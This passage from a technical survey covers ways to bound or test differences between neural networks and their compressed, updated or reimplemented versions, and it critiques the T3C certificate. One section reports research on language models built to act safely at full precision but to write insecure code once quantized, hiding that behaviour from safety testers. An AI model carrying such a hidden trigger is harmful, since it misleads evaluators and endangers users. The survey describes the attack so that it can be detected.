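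The integer program resolved many of these failures. Difference tracking alone proved 60% of 2,700 tasks, each with a one-hour limit. Adding the integer program settled 86%, either by proof or by counterexample. Giving the solver the difference bounds for hidden neurons raised this to 89%. To save time, Zhang and colleagues excluded the largest digit network and the two widest collision-avoidance regions from this test.

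Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, use zonotopes instead. They enclose rounding and clamping together in one sloping strip, so each neuron adds one error variable instead of two. A tighter version also records the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take, and solves linear programs at the end. They compared both versions with QEBVerif's first stage on ten collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, at 6, 8 and 10 bits. The table gives the average width of the interval that must contain the error. The last column counts the 8-bit inputs in each region:

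| Radius | Plain zonotopes | Tighter zonotopes | QEBVerif, first stage | Inputs in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 | 16,807 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 | 371,293 |
| 13 | 175 | 112 | 74 | 14 million |
| 19 | 512 | 327 | 194 | 90 million |
| 26 | 1,108 | 706 | 435 | 418 million |

The plain version took 0.002 seconds on average, and the other two took about half a second. But Zhang and colleagues' tolerances for these networks were between 0.05 and 0.4, so most of the intervals are far too wide to be useful. Debbas and colleagues bound the two networks separately and subtract the bounds. At radius 19, their results differed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, which suggests that they mostly measure looseness in the bounds on each network and very little of the effect of quantization.

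As the last column shows, networks this small can be checked more simply by running every input in the region. Zhang and colleagues define the region to contain only inputs that the quantized network can receive, so five input variables with seven possible values each give 16,807 combinations. A graphics processor could run both networks on all 418 million inputs in the widest region within minutes and find the exact maximum disagreement, including the effects of rounding. An image with 784 pixels allows up to 7⁷⁸⁴ combinations even at the smallest radius, so the bounds are necessary in that case.

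Other work proves properties of the compressed network alone. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) does this for the rounding scheme that popular software uses. Xu and Singh train networks to stay provably robust after pruning or quantization. If both versions are provably correct throughout the same neighbourhood, they must choose the same class there, but this training doesn't limit their disagreement elsewhere.

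### A fast certificate that is not a bound

Those methods stop at a few thousand neurons. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *T3C*, attach a certificate to much larger models, including a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. T3C compresses a model so that one file offers several settings, from small and fast to nearly complete. For each setting it estimates how far the output scores can move:

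> change in the scores ≤ the sum, over all layers, of sensitivity × weight change × input size.

The sensitivity is how strongly the final scores change when the layer's output changes. The weight change is the most that the difference between the old and new weights can stretch a vector of length 1. The input size is the length of the layer's input vector. A layer with sensitivity 2, weight change 0.01 and input size 5 adds 0.1 to the total.

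The result covers only a *calibration set*, a collection of sample inputs. A new input can produce larger values inside the network than any of the samples did. The figure for each setting is weaker still, because it uses the root-mean-square input size and so describes only the root-mean-square change. A root-mean-square change of 0.01 is compatible with a change of 1 on one input in 10,000. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help* (2026) also covers mean-square error, for quantization one layer at a time. Its theorems are computer-checked, but they don't bound the maximum error either.

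T3C also estimates the sensitivities instead of bounding them. It uses *power iteration*, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and measures how much the vector stretches. The measured stretch never exceeds the true maximum, and stopping after three to five steps tends to underestimate it. Lamaakal and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate can fail if it underestimates a sensitivity, and they recommend more steps. More steps bring the estimate closer to the true maximum but don't make it an upper bound.

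The formula would be invalid even with exact values. Suppose two layers each multiply their input by 1, and their compressed versions each multiply by 1.1. For an input of 1, the formula gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, but the output rises by 0.21, from 1 to 1.21. The formula misses 0.01 because it uses the second layer's input in the original network, which is 1, instead of its input in the compressed network, which is 1.1.

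A ReLU can cause a larger error. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight of 1 to get h, then outputs ReLU(h − 1). For an input of 0.9, h is 0.9 and the output is 0. Small changes in h don't affect the output there, so the sensitivity and the certificate are both zero. If compression changes the weight from 1 to 1.2, h rises to 1.08 and the output rises to 0.08.

For the formula to give a valid bound over a region, each sensitivity would have to be a Lipschitz constant that holds for every value the later layers might receive, and each input size would have to be the largest that the compressed network can produce anywhere in the region. The simplest such constant is the product of the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers. If each of 50 layers can enlarge a change by a factor of 1.2, the product is about 9,100, and the bound is probably useless.

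The published figures are also odd for a measure of compression error, which would normally fall as compression is reduced. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, the certificate is 0.14 at the most compressed setting, 0.12 at the middle one and 0.15 at the least compressed. T3C uses the certificate as a penalty during training and to warn operators about risky settings. An estimate may be good enough for both uses, but it can't replace a certified upper bound.

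Each setting also needs its own check. *When Can Depth Replace Precision* (2026) notes that verifying one compiled network cannot by itself establish a limit for a family of compressed networks. SimCert's certificates likewise apply to a single fixed network.

### Updates that are supposed to change something

Compression should preserve a model's behaviour, but people usually retrain a model to improve its behaviour. Suppose a lender's old model scores applicants without a credit history 0.3 too low. An update that fixes this will have a maximum deviation from the old model of at least 0.3. A tolerance of 0.05 would reject this update but could accept one that kept the fault.

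The lender could leave these applicants out of the region and require agreement on everyone else. This works well if a yes-or-no feature marks the group. It is harder if the fault affects everyone with less than two years of credit history, because a neural network can't drop the correction abruptly at the two-year mark. If the difference between the models changes by at most 0.15 per year of history, the correction needs at least two more years of history to fade from 0.3 to zero. The lender would then have to exclude applicants with up to four years of history, or accept larger deviations among them.

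Another option is to write the intended change into the reference. For example, the lender could require the new score to be 0.25 to 0.35 above the old one for applicants without a credit history, and within 0.05 of it for everyone else. Unlike leaving the group out, this also checks the size of the correction. The lender could add one-sided rules, such as that no applicant's score may fall by more than 0.02. However, this only works if someone can describe the improvement in advance, and a model retrained on another year of data may be slightly better in thousands of places that nobody could have listed beforehand.

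δ-Top-1 equivalence needs no such list, since it requires agreement only where the old model was confident. That suits an update meant to improve doubtful decisions, but it forbids the correction of confident mistakes, which may be the ones most worth correcting. The old model that treats an income of 999999 as real wealth probably approves those applicants with great confidence.

For a general retraining, expert review of the largest changes in each part of the region may therefore be more useful. The updated model also needs a separate accuracy test, because it can stay within every limit and still be worse on average.

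### Medical devices in the United States

US rules for medical devices allow a version of the listed-changes approach. The older route is substantial equivalence. In outline, a new device qualifies if it has the same intended use as one already on the market and is as safe and effective. Its technology must also be the same, or differ only in ways that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. This test does not limit how far the two devices' outputs may differ for any one patient. Wei and colleagues propose submitting a small maximum deviation as evidence, which would fit the test but is not required.

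FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can have future changes to an AI device authorised in advance. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new marketing application for each. Other changes may still require one. According to *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione), the agency recommends that the plan include the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

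A certified bound could be part of the validation, but nothing on that list is a worst-case bound. The guidance is also not binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

The FDA has not yet settled its approach to newer models. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

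### Models that misbehave only after quantization

Quantization errors are accidental when the supplier is honest, but a dishonest supplier can exploit them. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira and colleagues (2024) showed that a supplier can prepare a language model that behaves well at full precision but badly once quantized. In one test, the full-precision model wrote secure code 82.6% of the time, while the 8-bit version did so less than 3% of the time. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extends the finding to GGUF, a popular format for quantized models.

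People often download a full-precision model and quantize it on their own computer so that it fits in memory. If the publisher or the site hosting the file tests the model for safety, it tests the full-precision version, which the user never runs. High benchmark scores for that version can even help spread a model that is harmful once quantized.

The result also means that an update can have a large effect even if it changes each weight only slightly. Someone who can choose the starting weights can arrange for the small changes to add up.

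This hidden behaviour is much easier to detect than the cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues. If the share of secure code falls from 83% to 3%, a few dozen prompts will reveal the drop, provided the tester runs the quantized version. A supplier could make the bad behaviour rarer, and testers would then need more prompts, in line with the sample-size formula. Whoever quantizes a model should repeat the safety tests on the exact file that will be used.

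### Language models with the same weights and new code

The strongest guarantees for large language models concern reimplementation. Developers often publish a model in the HuggingFace Transformers library and serve it to users with faster software such as vLLM. The two programs should compute the same function, but they divide the work into different operations, and a mistake in either program may produce wrong output without crashing it.

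*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* tests Emerge on pairs of programs from these two libraries. The tool works roughly as follows:

1. It matches the inputs and weights of the two programs. In GPT-2, for example, one program stores a weight matrix with the rows and columns of the other exchanged.
2. It merges any steps that apply the same operation to inputs already known to be equal.
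3. It runs both programs and looks for other steps whose results agree to within about 0.01. Each such pair suggests a rule, such as that two differently named operations both multiply by a matrix and add a constant.
4. It checks the rule, merges the two steps if the rule passes, and continues until it reaches the outputs or gives up.

The check in step 4 is sometimes a proof by a logic solver. In GPT-2, the solver confirms that two ways of cutting a table into three parts agree whenever the table has the right width. For operations the solver cannot analyze internally, including vLLM's combined attention step, Emerge uses random tests. A verdict of "equivalent" may therefore depend partly on those tests. When Emerge cannot establish equivalence, it reports the first step that doesn't match, which helps with debugging. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 new problems that developers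 later confirmed.

Emerge can handle such large models because it never has to measure a difference. Algebraically identical steps agree for every input, so the user doesn't need to choose an input region and no error builds up with depth. A rule that holds in one layer also holds in the next. Once a single weight changes, the identity fails. To find how large the difference can get, the user then needs an input region and a bound that passes through every later layer. Rewriting rules provide neither, and they also leave out rounding.

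### Why region-wide bounds don't reach language models

For language models, the region of inputs to check can contain too many prompts to test them all. A language model reads *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each position in a prompt can hold any token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of length 20. If only one token in a 100-token prompt can change, there are about five million prompts, and a tester with enough time could run both models on all of them. If two can change, there are more than 10¹³ prompts.

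Verifiers work with boxes of real numbers so that they don't have to list every input. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and a verifier could draw a box around that list. But hardly any point in the box corresponds to a token, and the numbers for a replacement word usually fall far outside a small box, so a valid bound over the box could cover no prompt except the original.

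The architecture also makes the disagreement harder to bound. An *attention* layer computes how much each token draws on the others by multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input, then applying softmax. Products are hard to bound when their factors are related. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x · x lies between 0 and 1, but a method that treats the two factors as independent gives a range of −1 to 1. Lamaakal and colleagues also warn that attention can be very sensitive when the quantities it multiplies are large. The model applies dozens of these layers in sequence, and each enlarges the errors from the one before.

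In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN failed to solve more than a third of the problems on image transformers with about 70,000 parameters. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 100,000 times larger, and comparing two versions of it requires analysing both.

Text generation also has the difficulty that controllers have, because each token the model produces becomes part of its next input. One different token can change the rest of the answer, so a bound on the next token's probabilities does not bound the difference between two complete answers.

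### Comparing versions by sampling

Developers therefore compare versions of a language model on samples, and mostly through averages. Lamaakal and colleagues' evaluation of T3C is typical. They compressed TinyLlama, the model with 1.1 billion parameters, to three sizes and measured each version's *perplexity* on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is calculated from the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A value of 7 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens. They also compressed BERT, a model that classifies text, and averaged its scores on three language tasks:

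| Version | Size of TinyLlama | Perplexity (lower is better) | BERT's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3C, smallest | 210 MB | 6.88 | 81.8 |
| T3C, middle | 225 MB | 7.02 | 82.2 |
| T3C, largest | 244 MB | 7.10 | 82.4 |

The smallest version of TinyLlama has the best perplexity, although Lamaakal and colleagues argue that a larger budget should never make a model worse. BERT's scores do rise with size.

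Averages like these can hide large changes. An 8-bit version of TinyLlama made by another method had a perplexity of 7.04, almost the same as the 7.02 of T3C's middle version. A gap this small could arise if one model gave the correct token 17 times less probability than the other did at one position in every thousand and matched it everywhere else. Two models could also have equal perplexities and differ at every position, if the gains and losses cancelled.

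A paired comparison reveals more. The tester gives both versions the same prompts and compares the outputs one by one. For questions with short answers, the tester can count how many answers change, including changes from one wrong answer to another. For longer text, it helps to give both versions the same preceding words and compare their probabilities for the next token. Otherwise, a harmless wording change early in an answer makes everything after it look different.

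If the outputs are random, the tester also needs to know how often two runs of the old version give different answers to the same prompt. If they differ on 3% of prompts, a 4% disagreement between the old and new versions is mostly noise. The same 4% would be a real change if the old version always gave the same answer.

The sample-size formula also applies here, however large the model. If 4,603 randomly drawn prompts produce no unacceptable difference, the tester can be 99% confident that at most 0.1% of prompts from the same source would produce one. But users who try to provoke bad behaviour don't choose prompts at random, so testers of a public model also have to search for prompts on which the two versions disagree.
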